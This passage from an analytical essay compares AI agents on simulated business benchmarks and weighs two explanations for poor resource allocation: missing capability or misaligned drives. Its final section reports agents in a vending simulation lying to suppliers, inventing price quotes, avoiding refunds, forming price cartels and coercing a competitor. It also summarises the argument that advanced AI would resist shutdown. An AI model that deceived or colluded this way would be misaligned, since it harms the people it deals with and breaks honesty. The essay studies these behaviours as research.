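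The prompt in the main test gave the agents no objective. It asked them to "make the requested strategic decisions for the upcoming year", and the simulation likewise leaves students to decide what matters. The score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new battery's revenue in the final year. Allen and McDonald scaled each measure so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1. The scores depend heavily on these weights.

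| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Revenue from the new battery | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the old business | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| Invests in both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 |

The second agent wins when the three measures are weighted equally, but the first would win if profit made up more than about 54% of the score and the other two measures split the rest equally. Two of the three measures reward growth, and those two correlated at 0.76 across the models, so the composite partly counts the same success twice. An agent that assumed its employer wanted profit could earn a large one and still get a low score.

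Allen and McDonald tested this explanation with a second prompt, which told the agents to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping existing markets profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than before. The lighter models that had led the first test, such as o3-mini, did much worse because they spent too heavily on the new battery and the firm fired them for their losses. Average scores were lower than under the open-ended prompt, but newer models now generally scored higher than older ones.

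The missing goal does not fully explain the newer models' lower scores. Even with the second prompt, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower than the lighter models had without it. In the main test, the firm also fired the newest models sooner, which is a poor result whatever their goal.

In another version of the test, models could not be fired. GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-5, then came first overall, and o3-mini fell well down the ranking. Much of o3-mini's earlier success had come from cautious pricing that kept it from being fired, rather than from investing in the new battery. GPT-5 and o3 still made high profits and neglected the new technology, so they do this whether or not they can be fired.

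The researchers ran hundreds of simulations across about 70 combinations of model and test condition, so few models can have had more than about a dozen runs in any one condition. The simulation is deterministic, so every run used the same market. On this evidence, some newer models favour the existing business when they are not given a goal. The evidence that they are worse at allocating a budget towards a known goal is much weaker.

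### Two start-ups

*YC-Bench* offers a better comparison of model tiers because it includes several models from the same maker and generation. The agent runs a firm that starts with $200,000 and earns money only by completing contracts. The agent decides which contracts to accept and which employees to assign. Completing a contract raises the pay of everyone who worked on it, and missing a deadline costs the firm 35% of the advertised fee. About a third of contracts come from clients who secretly add work after the firm accepts the contract.

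In this simulation, repeated work for a client builds trust, which makes that client's later jobs up to 50% smaller and unlocks better-paid ones. But each completed job slightly reduces trust with all the other clients. The best models concentrated on one or two clients within about the first 60 days. Models that spread their work widely got little reduction in job size, and rising wages overtook their income.

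Claude Opus 4.6 finished its three runs with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. No other model finished with more than about half as much, and seven of the 12 lost money. In both the GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 families, the highest-tier model therefore finished with at least about twice as much money as the cheaper models tested, which were GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

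A model's tier did not predict how well it would do against models from other makers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's highest-tier model in the test, did not reach $1 million, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than the lighter Gemini 3 Flash. GLM-5 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 at one eleventh of the running cost.

Chen and colleagues also ran each model three times in their simulated software start-up, which begins with $1 million and no customers, and compared the models by their best runs. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million. All three are recent flagships, and Claude Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. However, even these three didn't make a profit every time, so their best runs overstate what they can do reliably.

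Claude Fable 5 kept changing its strategy for the firm until late in the run and kept a modest number of customers throughout. Claude Opus 4.8 tried many things early and built a larger customer base and a cash reserve, then became passive and lost every customer midway through. Claude Opus 4.7 began cutting costs and saving cash sooner. Claude Opus 4.8's final balance does not show that its business had collapsed.

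In the start-up simulation, none of the models did as well as a simple program that followed fixed rules. Even the newest models earned less than they could have by following those rules, which takes no judgement. In the football simulation, every model beat such a program. This doesn't necessarily mean that the start-up is harder to run, because how well a fixed rule works depends on how well its author understands the simulation.

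### Vending machines and coffee

The vending machine test has the longest record of successive model versions. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has each model run a simulated vending business for a year and scores it by its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version of the test averages each model's score over five runs and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000.

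Newer models have mostly earned more. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had beaten GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both older. An undated summary of the leaderboard, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, gives the averages in the middle column:

| Model | Average final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7,204 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | $6,144 | 9.8% |
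| GPT-5.3-Codex | $5,940 | 9.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | $5,634 | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 8.7% |

These second-hand figures are less reliable than the laboratory's own. The gain from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 is only about 3%, which could easily be due to chance because each model had just five runs. All five models were far below the human estimate.

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a newer version of the test, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). It competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on the same street. The agents could email one another and tried to coordinate their prices. These market conditions, as well as the model, may have contributed to the higher balance.

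Claude Fable 5, which led both the football and the software simulations, may be an exception to the upward trend. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a page that collects news about that company, reports that the model underperformed at selling snacks, but it gives no score.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supply chain of farmers, roasters and retailers over several months. Each tested model runs a roaster and tries to maximise net income by negotiating and trading with the other firms. Stronger models made offers and contacted trading partners on their own initiative, while weaker ones mostly reacted. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept reasoning coherently but repeatedly took no action, and earned little. If "stronger" here means higher-earning, the finding shows that active traders earn more, but not that a model's general ability predicts its income.

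### The same model in different simulations

Some models rank very differently from one simulation to another. GPT-5.4 passed in nearly every month of EnterpriseArena and went bankrupt in all five runs, yet it was one of the three best models in *YC-Bench* and second in the summary of vending scores. Claude Opus 4.8 was among the three best models in the software start-up simulation but came 12th of 15 in the football simulation.

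The simulations treat inactivity differently, which may explain some of this. A firm in *YC-Bench* has no income until the agent accepts a contract, so doing nothing fails quickly and visibly. In EnterpriseArena, a passive agent looks safe for about two years. A model that tends to wait could do well in *YC-Bench* and fail in EnterpriseArena with the same planning ability.

EnterpriseArena is therefore a poor basis for a general rule about larger models. In the other simulations, the top-tier or newest model does better more often than it does worse, but the advantage varies by maker and is sometimes absent.

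| Simulation | What varied | Runs per model | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football club, Wang and colleagues | Maker, tier and generation | 3 | Higher for Anthropic's newest flagship; no clear difference between OpenAI's tiers or Google's versions |
| Battery maker, Allen and McDonald, no stated goal | Release date, maker and tier | Hundreds in total | Up until early 2025, then down |
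| Battery maker, Allen and McDonald, stated goal | Release date, maker and tier | Hundreds in total | Up with release date |
| Contract firm, *YC-Bench* | Maker and tier | 3 | Up with tier for OpenAI and Anthropic; mixed across makers |
| Software start-up, Chen and colleagues | Maker and generation | 3 | Recent flagships best, all below a fixed rule |
| Vending machine, Epoch AI | Maker and generation | 5 | Mostly up, with one reported exception |
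| Coffee roaster, *CoffeeBench* | Models of different strength | – | Stronger models trade more actively |

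## Explanation one: the models lack an ability

Han and colleagues describe long-horizon allocation as "a distinct capability gap for current LLM agents". On this view, the agents in EnterpriseArena go bankrupt because they cannot do what the task requires. The claim could refer to several failings, and a larger model would help with some more than others.

### What counts as a capability gap

An agent has a capability gap if it falls short of what the task allows even when it is trying to reach the assigned goal. "Trying" here means only that its choices are directed at that goal. Three scores make the definition exact. A is the best average score that any policy could reach with the agent's tools and information. B is the score the agent would reach if all its choices were directed at the assigned goal, and C is the score it actually reaches. Then

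A − C = (A − B) + (B − C),

where A − B is the capability gap and B − C is the loss from pursuing something else. Researchers can measure C and can often show that A is at least a certain size, but they can't observe B directly. In EnterpriseArena, the two experts outscored Qwen3.5-9B, the best model, by about $73 million on average. If the experts' average is a fair lower estimate of A, the model fell short by at least that much, and the scores alone cannot show how much of this was a capability gap.

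The size of the gap also depends on the harness. For example, one model went from never surviving EnterpriseArena to usually surviving it when given Lu and colleagues' map of the task. Saying that a model lacks an ability therefore means that it lacks the ability in a particular harness.

Long allocation tasks require at least five abilities that can fail separately. The last column of the table shows what to expect from a larger model, though this is partly guesswork.

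| Ability | How it fails | Expected effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the state | The agent acts on a wrong or outdated picture of its cash, stock or orders | Fewer errors, since larger models carry out simple updates more reliably |
| Estimating hidden quantities | The agent misjudges prices or partners that it cannot observe directly | Better conclusions from the data it has, but not necessarily better data |
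| Linking late results to early choices | The agent repeats a mistake because the cost arrives much later | Little change, unless the model already knows how such businesses work |
| Keeping a plan in memory | The agent loses its plan between steps or buries it in old notes | Small, because the harness and the agent's note-taking matter more |
| Acting on what it knows | The agent states a good policy and does not follow it | Unclear, and the failure could become more common if knowledge grows faster than execution |

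If most agents failed because they lost track of the state, it would be surprising for larger models to do no better. That result would be much less surprising if most failures came from poor note-taking or from not acting on known policies.

### The argument from human success

The case for a capability gap in EnterpriseArena runs as follows:

1. The prompt told the agents what the goal was.
2. The harness gave them the tools they needed.
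3. People succeeded with the same tools.
4. The agents therefore lack an ability that those people have.

The premise about the goal holds in EnterpriseArena, where the agent must first keep the company solvent and then maximise its final value. It fails in the main version of Allen and McDonald's battery simulation, which gave the agents no objective, so the argument cannot explain low scores there.

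The tools in EnterpriseArena are sufficient, since the experts succeeded with them, but the bank-balance tool returns a single number and doesn't explain why it changed. Getting more complete information uses up a month's action, on top of the small charge for each call. The experts also remembered earlier months, so some of the agents' failures may have occurred because the harness removed the agents' memory.

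The premise that humans succeed rests on two experts in one benchmark. Both survived, but with only two runs, the 95% interval for the experts' survival rate is 16% to 100%. They probably had an advantage over the typical model, because both would survive only about 3% of the time if they were no more likely to survive than the ten models with five runs each. But two runs are too few to show that the experts were more reliable than Qwen3.5-9B, which survived four of its five runs.

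The experts may also have been familiar with the simulator. Han and colleagues had its financial trajectories checked for realism by two finance professionals, who had the same lengths of experience as the two who played. If they were the same people and checked the trajectories before playing, they had already seen how the company's cash and debt tend to change.

Human results elsewhere are mixed. Most of the beginners in the football simulation lost their jobs for good. In the original vending test, one person played for five hours and finished with $844, less than the two best models averaged. Epoch AI notes that the human figure for the newer vending test is only an estimate.

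The argument only requires that someone can succeed with the available tools and information, not that people generally do better than the models. Two successful runs are reasonable evidence that someone can. But an agent pursuing some other goal would also fail at a feasible task, so the conclusion also depends on the agents having tried to reach the assigned goal. Looking at how agents fail is more informative than comparing their scores with people's.

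### Losing track of the business

Some of the clearest failures to track the state come from early 2025. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a vending machine with $500 in starting cash and a $2 daily fee. The agent ordered stock by email and told a second agent when to fill the machine. The harness showed the model the last 30,000 tokens of its history at each step and let it save notes. Most models had five runs of up to 2,000 messages each.

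Many collapses began with a small mistake about a delivery. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that day the agent asked its helper to stock the machine. The goods had not arrived, so the helper reported an error. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting until later in the day, but it often drew a much larger false conclusion.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that its business had closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and then emailed the supplier legal threats every day over goods it already had. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing tool names as ordinary text, so it carried out no actions for about 1,300 messages.

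Backlund and Petersson also tested whether agents fail because their context window, the stretch of history they can see, fills up. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day sales stopped and the average day the window filled was only 0.17. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its window filled, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. They concluded that full windows do not account for the breakdowns.

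That low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and rises to 0.81 without it. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. Even the higher correlation doesn't show that full windows cause failure, because a model that uses few messages per simulated day will tend to fill its window later and fail later.

A full window could also do harm in two ways. The long input may confuse the model, though this should stop getting worse once the window is full. The model also starts to forget at that point, because each new message pushes an old one out. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their windows had filled, as forgetting would predict. But GPT-4o mini did worse with larger windows than with smaller ones, which is hard to explain by forgetting. That test covered only one fairly weak model, with five runs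 per setting. The transcripts are better evidence, since they show many agents misreading a delivery date rather than forgetting it.

Models score much higher on later versions of the vending test, but the main result is the final bank balance, which cannot show which errors have disappeared. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of vending businesses, criticizes final outcomes in general for the same reason and also measures performance at individual sites.

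The football simulation gives more direct evidence that recent models can keep track of a business. Wang and colleagues had a language model check the notebooks from the first seven years of the Arena, the run in which the models managed rival clubs. The checker found no model that invented its finances or lost track of its league position. The harness helps a great deal, because it shows the agent its league position and cash at every decision. In EnterpriseArena, where an agent has to ask for its balance, GPT-5.4 relied on old figures until the company failed.

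### Prices the agent cannot see

To buy a player in the football simulation, a model must estimate the lowest price the other club will accept. The models made a median of 30 offers for each completed signing. Claude Fable 5 needed 9 and Gemini 3.5 Flash needed 73, while the scripted oracle needed one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn what sellers would accept, even after hundreds of rejections.

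The oracle is an unfair standard because it reads the seller's price directly. An agent without that information has to guess, and each rejection makes the player more expensive. In an invented example, the seller would accept 50 million at first and raises this by 3% after every refusal. A buyer who starts at 30 million and raises each bid by 10% succeeds on the ninth offer and pays 64 million, while one who raises each bid by only 3% from the same start never succeeds. An agent may therefore make many offers because it is too cautious, even if it is able to learn.

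The number of offers per signing also covers the whole run, so it cannot show whether later bids were better than earlier ones. Claude Fable 5's low figure is based on very few purchases. Against scripted opponents, it made about nine offers in 20 years, all in the first two seasons, which implies about one signing. It bought no one after that and still came first, so poor price estimates may have hurt the other models less than the comparison with the oracle suggests. In the Arena, where rival models competed for players, Claude Fable 5 made 91 offers.

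People found the market difficult too. One human player said that their low offers annoyed sellers and that they had to pay more afterwards. The models may be about as bad as beginners at a hard problem.

The harm from misjudging a hidden quantity is clearer in *YC-Bench*, a simulated start-up where some clients secretly add work to a contract. *YC-Bench* attributes 47% of bankruptcies to agents' failure to identify these clients. An agent that keeps accepting their contracts is probably failing at something the task requires, since the extra work earns it nothing.

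### Late results and lost plans

A football club's season depends on many earlier decisions about wages, training and transfers. The human players most often complained that they couldn't tell which decision had caused a bad season. One player kept losing with the strongest available team, then won with a weaker one after several injuries, and did not know why.

An agent that reads too much into such results may keep changing course. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its formation or playing style an average of 31 times per run and came last, while Claude Fable 5 never changed either and came first. But the relation between tactical changes and scores varied across the three worlds, so Wang and colleagues dropped the measure. There is still little evidence that models do badly because they cannot link late results to early choices.

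There is more evidence about memory, because an agent's plans in the football simulation survive only in its notebook. Wang and colleagues compared the notebook's text at the end of each season with its text a year earlier. A similarity score of 1 means nothing changed, and 0 means the agent replaced everything.

| Model | Average similarity | Rank among 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.91 | 4 |
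| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.81 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.31 | 15 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.23 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.20 | 11 |

Wang and colleagues see two opposite failures. GPT-5.6 Sol kept adding to its notes until old information crowded out the current situation, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max rewrote so much each season that no plan lasted. Claude Fable 5 kept the outline of its strategy and updated the details.

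The scores do not support this account very well. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth despite its overgrown notebook, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last even though its similarity was close to the winner's. When ranking the models on memory, the researchers treated a similarity of 0.35 as ideal because the better models were near it, so the ranking is not independent evidence that notebooks with that similarity help. The measure also compares only wording, so similarity could be high for an agent that kept a bad plan unchanged and low for one that reworded a good plan every year.

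In *YC-Bench*, the strongest predictor of success was use of the scratchpad, the only way to keep information after the harness removes old messages. This is a correlation, and better models may simply take more notes. Writing notes also isn't enough. In the original vending test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never looked at it again. The best causal evidence comes from EnterpriseArena, where survival jumped when Lu and colleagues' map gained a step for looking up notes. At least part of that agent's capability gap therefore came from how it used its memory.

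### Knowing the policy and not following it

In year 10 of the football Arena, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in its notebook that it should spend idle cash on better players. In year 19, it noted that the score discounted its reserves and that it should spend them on young players. It still finished with about 2,100 million credits in idle reserves and came 12th of 16 managers. Wang and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap, meaning that the agent states the right policy but does not carry it out.

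The policy in the notes was sound. The club's net worth includes players at 80% of their value but excess cash at 30%. Spending 100 million of excess cash on players at a fair price therefore takes 30 million off net worth and adds 80 million, a gain of 50 million before wages.

It is less clear why the agent didn't follow its own advice. A club can spend money on players only if other clubs accept its offers, and most models' offers failed. More players would also have meant a higher wage bill, and the agent had already lost its job or become insolvent once in the Arena. Counting its serious bids after year 10 would help explain its behavior. Many rejected bids would suggest that it estimated prices poorly, while few bids would confirm that it did not act on its advice.

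*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler experiment without these complications. Google's Gemma 2 models were given a row of coloured buttons with different average rewards. Each model had 50 presses to earn as much total reward as it could, so it had to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

A standard method for this problem gives each button the value

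average reward so far + √(2 × ln(t) ÷ n),

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is larger for buttons with few presses. An untried button has an infinite value, so the method tries every button once before repeating any. The researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out this method, calculate the values and then choose accordingly. They ran it on 64 sets of buttons.

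The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even then, it usually pressed the best button it had already tried, which Schmied and colleagues call a greedy choice. They report 58% greedy choices and 21% correct ones. These may be shares of all decisions, since the paper's breakdown of cases with correct calculations adds up to 87%. If so, about two thirds of the correct calculations led to a greedy choice, close to the 64% in the paper's introduction.

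The paper's example shows that "knowing" overstates what the model understood. The model gave green a value of 1.47, blue 1.17 and the untried buttons infinity. It then contradicted this calculation by writing that green had the highest value, and pressed green. The researchers counted reasoning as correct if the calculated values pointed to the right button, even if the model then drew the wrong conclusion. At least some of the measured gap is therefore faulty reasoning, not a failure to act on a decision.

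The greedy choices also all involve the same error, which is passing over an untried button. Once the model has tried every button, the best one it has tried is the best one overall, and the researchers count pressing it as correct. When the harness made the model try every button first, the 27-billion-parameter version did almost as well as the standard method. It could use information well but did not collect enough of it on its own.

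### What size and training changed

Larger Gemma models were less likely to repeat a poor choice. When the history showed the same button many times but a better one was available, the 2-billion-parameter model chose the repeated button 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

Size helped less with exploration. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average, while the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters both tried about 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. When the buttons were labelled with numbers instead of colours, the largest model tried almost 90%, so changing the labels had a greater effect than tripling the number of parameters. Schmied and colleagues measured the knowing-doing gap only in the largest model, so their results don't show whether it grows or shrinks with size.

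They then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning, and both earned more reward. The share of buttons that the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for trying new buttons during training raised the share further, from about 50% to 70%. Training on examples from the standard method brought the smallest model close to that method's results.

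Schmied and colleagues say that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones, so their results support this claim only indirectly. The results do show that a small model can learn to explore much better without getting larger. The experiment used models from 2024 and a task in which pressing one button never makes another unavailable, so its percentages may not apply to newer agents running a business.

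### Whether failing to act is a lack of ability

One objection is that a model that can state the right policy already has the knowledge it needs, so its failure to follow the policy must have some other cause. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, recognized that idle cash was a problem, so it did not lack that knowledge.

The usual reply is that carrying out a policy is also an ability. A learner driver may know how to correct a skid and still fail to do it on an icy road. Similarly, an agent may write good advice about its strategy but not use it when choosing between several urgent offers. Under the definition above, this is a capability gap if the agent would still fail while trying to reach the assigned goal.

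The reply is convincing for the button task. The prompt told the model to maximise its reward and follow a particular method, but in the printed example it misread its own calculation, which suggests that it couldn't apply the method reliably. Claude Opus 4.8's case is harder to classify. The model reached the same conclusion twice, nine years apart, and could see its notebook at every decision. It may have been unable to turn a general plan into successful purchases, or it may tend to keep cash even when the score rewards spending it.

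## Explanation two: the models pursue something else

Claude Opus 4.8 may have kept its idle cash in the football simulation because its choices favoured holding money, even though the score rewarded spending it. In that case the loss counts towards B − C, the part of an agent's shortfall that comes from pursuing something other than the assigned goal.

### What counts as a drive

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the word "drive" its usual meaning in this field in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Money, materials and computing power help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues a goal will tend to acquire them even if nobody asked it to. It will also tend to protect itself and its goal, since it can't pursue that goal if someone switches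 it off or changes the goal.

Omohundro argued, for example, that without special precautions a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. The argument allows exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions one, a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

The chess robot gathers resources because they help it win, so it has no reason to gather them where they don't help. In most management simulations, money is the score or a large part of it, so an agent that sought money for Omohundro's reasons would do well in EnterpriseArena. The drives he describes can cause poor allocation only in an agent that already has another goal that competes with the one in the prompt.

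A misaligned drive, in the sense needed here, is a stable tendency to pursue something other than the assigned goal, which persists when it costs the agent score. To count as one, a tendency must meet three conditions:

1. In varied situations, the agent's choices bring about a particular outcome more than choices directed at the goal would.
2. They keep doing so when the agent has the information to see what this costs.
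3. If something blocks the usual way to the outcome, the agent takes another way.

The definition concerns choices only, so it doesn't require feelings or intentions.

Several other causes can produce the same behaviour for a while. An agent that runs a shop might leave most of its money in the bank, even though buying stock would raise its score.

| Cause | Why the money stays in the bank | When the behaviour should stop |
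|---|---|---|
| Misaligned drive | The agent's choices favour holding money in any task | Not even when money in the bank scores nothing |
| Habit copied from training text | Business writing often recommends a reserve | When the situation no longer resembles that writing |
| Obedience to a badly worded instruction | The prompt says never to risk running out of cash | When someone rewrites the prompt |
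| Continuation of a recent pattern | The agent has bought nothing for the past 30 days | When the harness removes the history |
| One-off mistake | The agent misread its balance | When it next reads the balance correctly |

A drive and a habit are the hardest to tell apart, because training can make a habit very stable. A habit is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as refusing to borrow, while a drive is directed at an outcome, such as having money. An agent with a drive to have money would borrow if that were the best way to get it.

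### Four small tasks

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, report behaviour that looks much like a drive. They gave two lightweight models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, a set of very simple tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per task for each model. At every step, the model received the rules, its full history of actions and rewards, and the current state, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

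The harness listed the rewards for each objective separately and never added them up. The prompts asked the model to learn from the results of its actions and "optimise for the best rewards".

In the sustainability task, the agent harvests potatoes from a stock that regrows according to the formula

next stock = min(20, (stock − harvest + 1)^1.1).

An agent that lets the stock reach 20 can take five potatoes every step indefinitely, because the 15 it leaves grow back to 20. One that strips the field gets only one potato a step from then on. A separate penalty discourages large swings in the harvest.

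Another task is modelled on homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar within a healthy range. The agent must keep an internal level near a target. The level changes at random by between −5 and +3 at each step, so it falls by one on average, and the agent can raise it by consuming food. Each unit consumed earns one point. If the level is more than ten from the target, the agent loses ten points for every unit of distance. A harder version has two levels, which move independently, and the agent chooses how much to consume for each.

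In the last task, the agent divides up to ten units a step between two totals, which start at 110 and 120. The larger a total is, the less each additional unit earns, and a penalty grows with the gap between the totals. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran this task with and without a hint in the prompt that balancing the totals is beneficial.

### Good starts and runaway endings

Both models mostly succeeded when they had a single level to maintain. In the potato task, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much and slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini let the stock build up and then took too little. At the end of one run, GPT-4o mini had the stock at its maximum but was still cycling through harvests of two, three and four potatoes, averaging three per step when it could have had five.

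The worst failures came in tasks with two objectives. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first level within ten of its target in every step the paper prints, but it kept raising the second level. At step 99 it consumed 325 units for the second level, which earned 325 points and incurred a penalty of about 110,000. The run ended with that level 10,978 above its target.

In the balancing task, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first total from step 11 to step 100 and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. This was a poor choice even without the penalty for imbalance. By the paper's formula, the harvests in that run earned about 254 points, whereas an even final split would have earned about 337.

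Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates. They report that some runs succeeded throughout and that many went well for tens of steps before the model's behaviour changed. Their examples come from numbered files that hold only runs with failures. The numbering suggests that at least nine of GPT-4o mini's ten runs with two levels failed in some way, as did at least six of Claude 3.5 Haiku's ten runs of the balancing task without the hint. These counts may include mild failures such as needless repetition. The models did better with the hint, but some runs still failed.

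The researchers emphasise that the models behaved well at first and failed when the context window was far from full, so their instructions were still in the context. But the good period was sometimes very short. In the printed runs of the two-level task, runaway consumption began at steps 8, 42 and 67, and in the balancing task two models were concentrating on one total by steps 6 and 11. Some errors therefore began without a long horizon, although a long horizon gave them time to grow.

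### A drive to maximise, or a number series

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the failures to a runaway optimiser, a system that maximises one quantity at the expense of everything else. The comparison describes the outcome well, but it does not easily explain the cause in GPT-4o mini's worst run. Food was unlimited and the two levels followed the same kind of rule, so a drive to consume should have pushed both up. Instead, the model kept managing the first level competently while the second passed 10,000.

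The explanation that the models misread the instructions has the same problem. The prompt doesn't say how to weigh the separate rewards, so a model might conceivably maximise the points for consumption and ignore the penalties, but that model too would have overfed both levels.

GPT-4o mini was apparently just continuing a number series. From step 31 to step 35, it chose 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 for the second level, and at step 99 it was still adding five each time. When the first level ran low, it paused the series to top that level up and then resumed it, with 80 at step 45, zero at step 46 and 85 at step 47.

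In another run, with the second level already more than 200 above its target, the same model chose 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 in consecutive steps. The paper labels this run unbounded maximisation "without a pattern". But the choices form an obvious pattern, and a system maximising its consumption would have no reason to count down.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's run in the balancing task looks similar. Its allocations to the first total rose from 5 to 9 one unit at a time, stayed at 9 for three steps, then reached the limit of 10 and stayed there until the end. This was sensible at first, because the first total had started behind, but the model continued the series even though the totals were almost equal by step 7. GPT-4o mini gave the second total 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 units in its first six steps, although its prompt included the hint about balance.

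Training on text prepares a language model to continue a series. If the history contains 15, 20 and 25, 30 is a very likely next number, regardless of the penalties. The researchers chose these runs as illustrations, so the series may be less regular in the rest of their data.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose put this explanation, which they call self-imitation drift, first among their four hypotheses. They also suggest that models fall back on maximising when they are unsure, because reinforcement learning usually treats more reward as better without limit. Their third hypothesis is that training combines different rewards in a simple sum, which teaches models to favour all of one thing and none of another. The fourth is that long, repetitive runs shift a model's internal activity towards erratic behaviour, which they cautiously compare to stress or boredom in people.

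Only the maximising hypothesis describes anything close to a drive, and it does not explain the countdown. The researchers present their results as evidence about behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism. They leave open whether the failures are limits of capability or biases from training.

The two-level task is also harder than it looks. An agent that has overshot can only wait for the level to fall, which it does by about one unit a step. If the level is 30 units above the target, the agent must do nothing for around 20 steps to return to the permitted range, and it receives a penalty at nearly every step. A model could easily infer from those penalties that waiting is wrong.

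Two experiments described earlier make self-imitation more plausible. In the button task, the smallest Gemma model nearly always repeated whichever button filled its history, while the largest rarely did. In the running-total task, errors in the history did not affect Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning. BioBlue used small models that replied with only numbers, which is probably the setting where self-imitation is most likely. If so, larger models that reason before they answer should do much better on these tasks.

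### Which allocation failures fit a drive

The most common failure in EnterpriseArena is to pass month after month until the company goes bankrupt, which does not fit a drive to acquire resources. An agent with such a drive would have asked for money constantly, and doing so would have raised its score. GPT-5.4 seems to have asked once in five runs. Omohundro expected such drives in more advanced systems, so if the models had one, the larger models should have raised more money. The larger Qwen model raised less than a third as much as the smaller one, partly because its companies failed sooner.

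A drive towards caution would fit GPT-5.4 better. It wrote that it wanted to avoid debt and dilution, and it went bankrupt avoiding both. But a month before the bankruptcy it also wrote that cash was healthy, so it did not knowingly accept that outcome. Business writing is full of warnings about debt and dilution, and a habit copied from such text would look the same as a drive towards caution. GPT-5.4 also did well in *YC-Bench*, where a passive firm earns nothing, so whatever held it back in EnterpriseArena does not affect it in every task.

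Idle cash at the football club and the preference for the old product in the battery simulation could reflect either hoarding or caution. The main battery test doesn't show which, because its agents had no assigned goal to depart from.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, in a second simulation, Claude Opus 4.8 often left its vending machine mostly empty, which could reflect a reluctance to spend. But it also wired roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Claude Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership". An agent that strongly preferred to keep cash would be unlikely to fall for such a scheme. Poor judgement about what to buy explains the results of both simulations at least as well as hoarding does.

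### Lies and cartels in the vending test

The clearest cases of misbehaviour come from agents that were allocating resources well. In the vending test, each agent is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after a year. According to Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview each formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds or used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

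Claude Opus 4.6 set a record at the time, with $8,018 against the previous best of $5,478, as *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports. Claude World, a site that covers the Claude models, gives some details of how it did so:

- It listed "refund avoidance" among its successes at the end of the year, with savings of hundreds of dollars.
- It told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought exclusively from them, which was false, and got a 40% discount.
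- It invented competing price quotes.
- In the Arena, a version of the test in which several models compete, it recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel.

Mythos Preview went further by turning a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and then threatening to cut off its supply to control its prices, according to Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026).

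The models' assigned goal was a high bank balance, and withholding a refund keeps the balance higher. They did what the prompt asked, though most people would want a manager to behave differently, so none of this is a misaligned drive by the definition above. The closest match in the table is obedience to a badly worded instruction.

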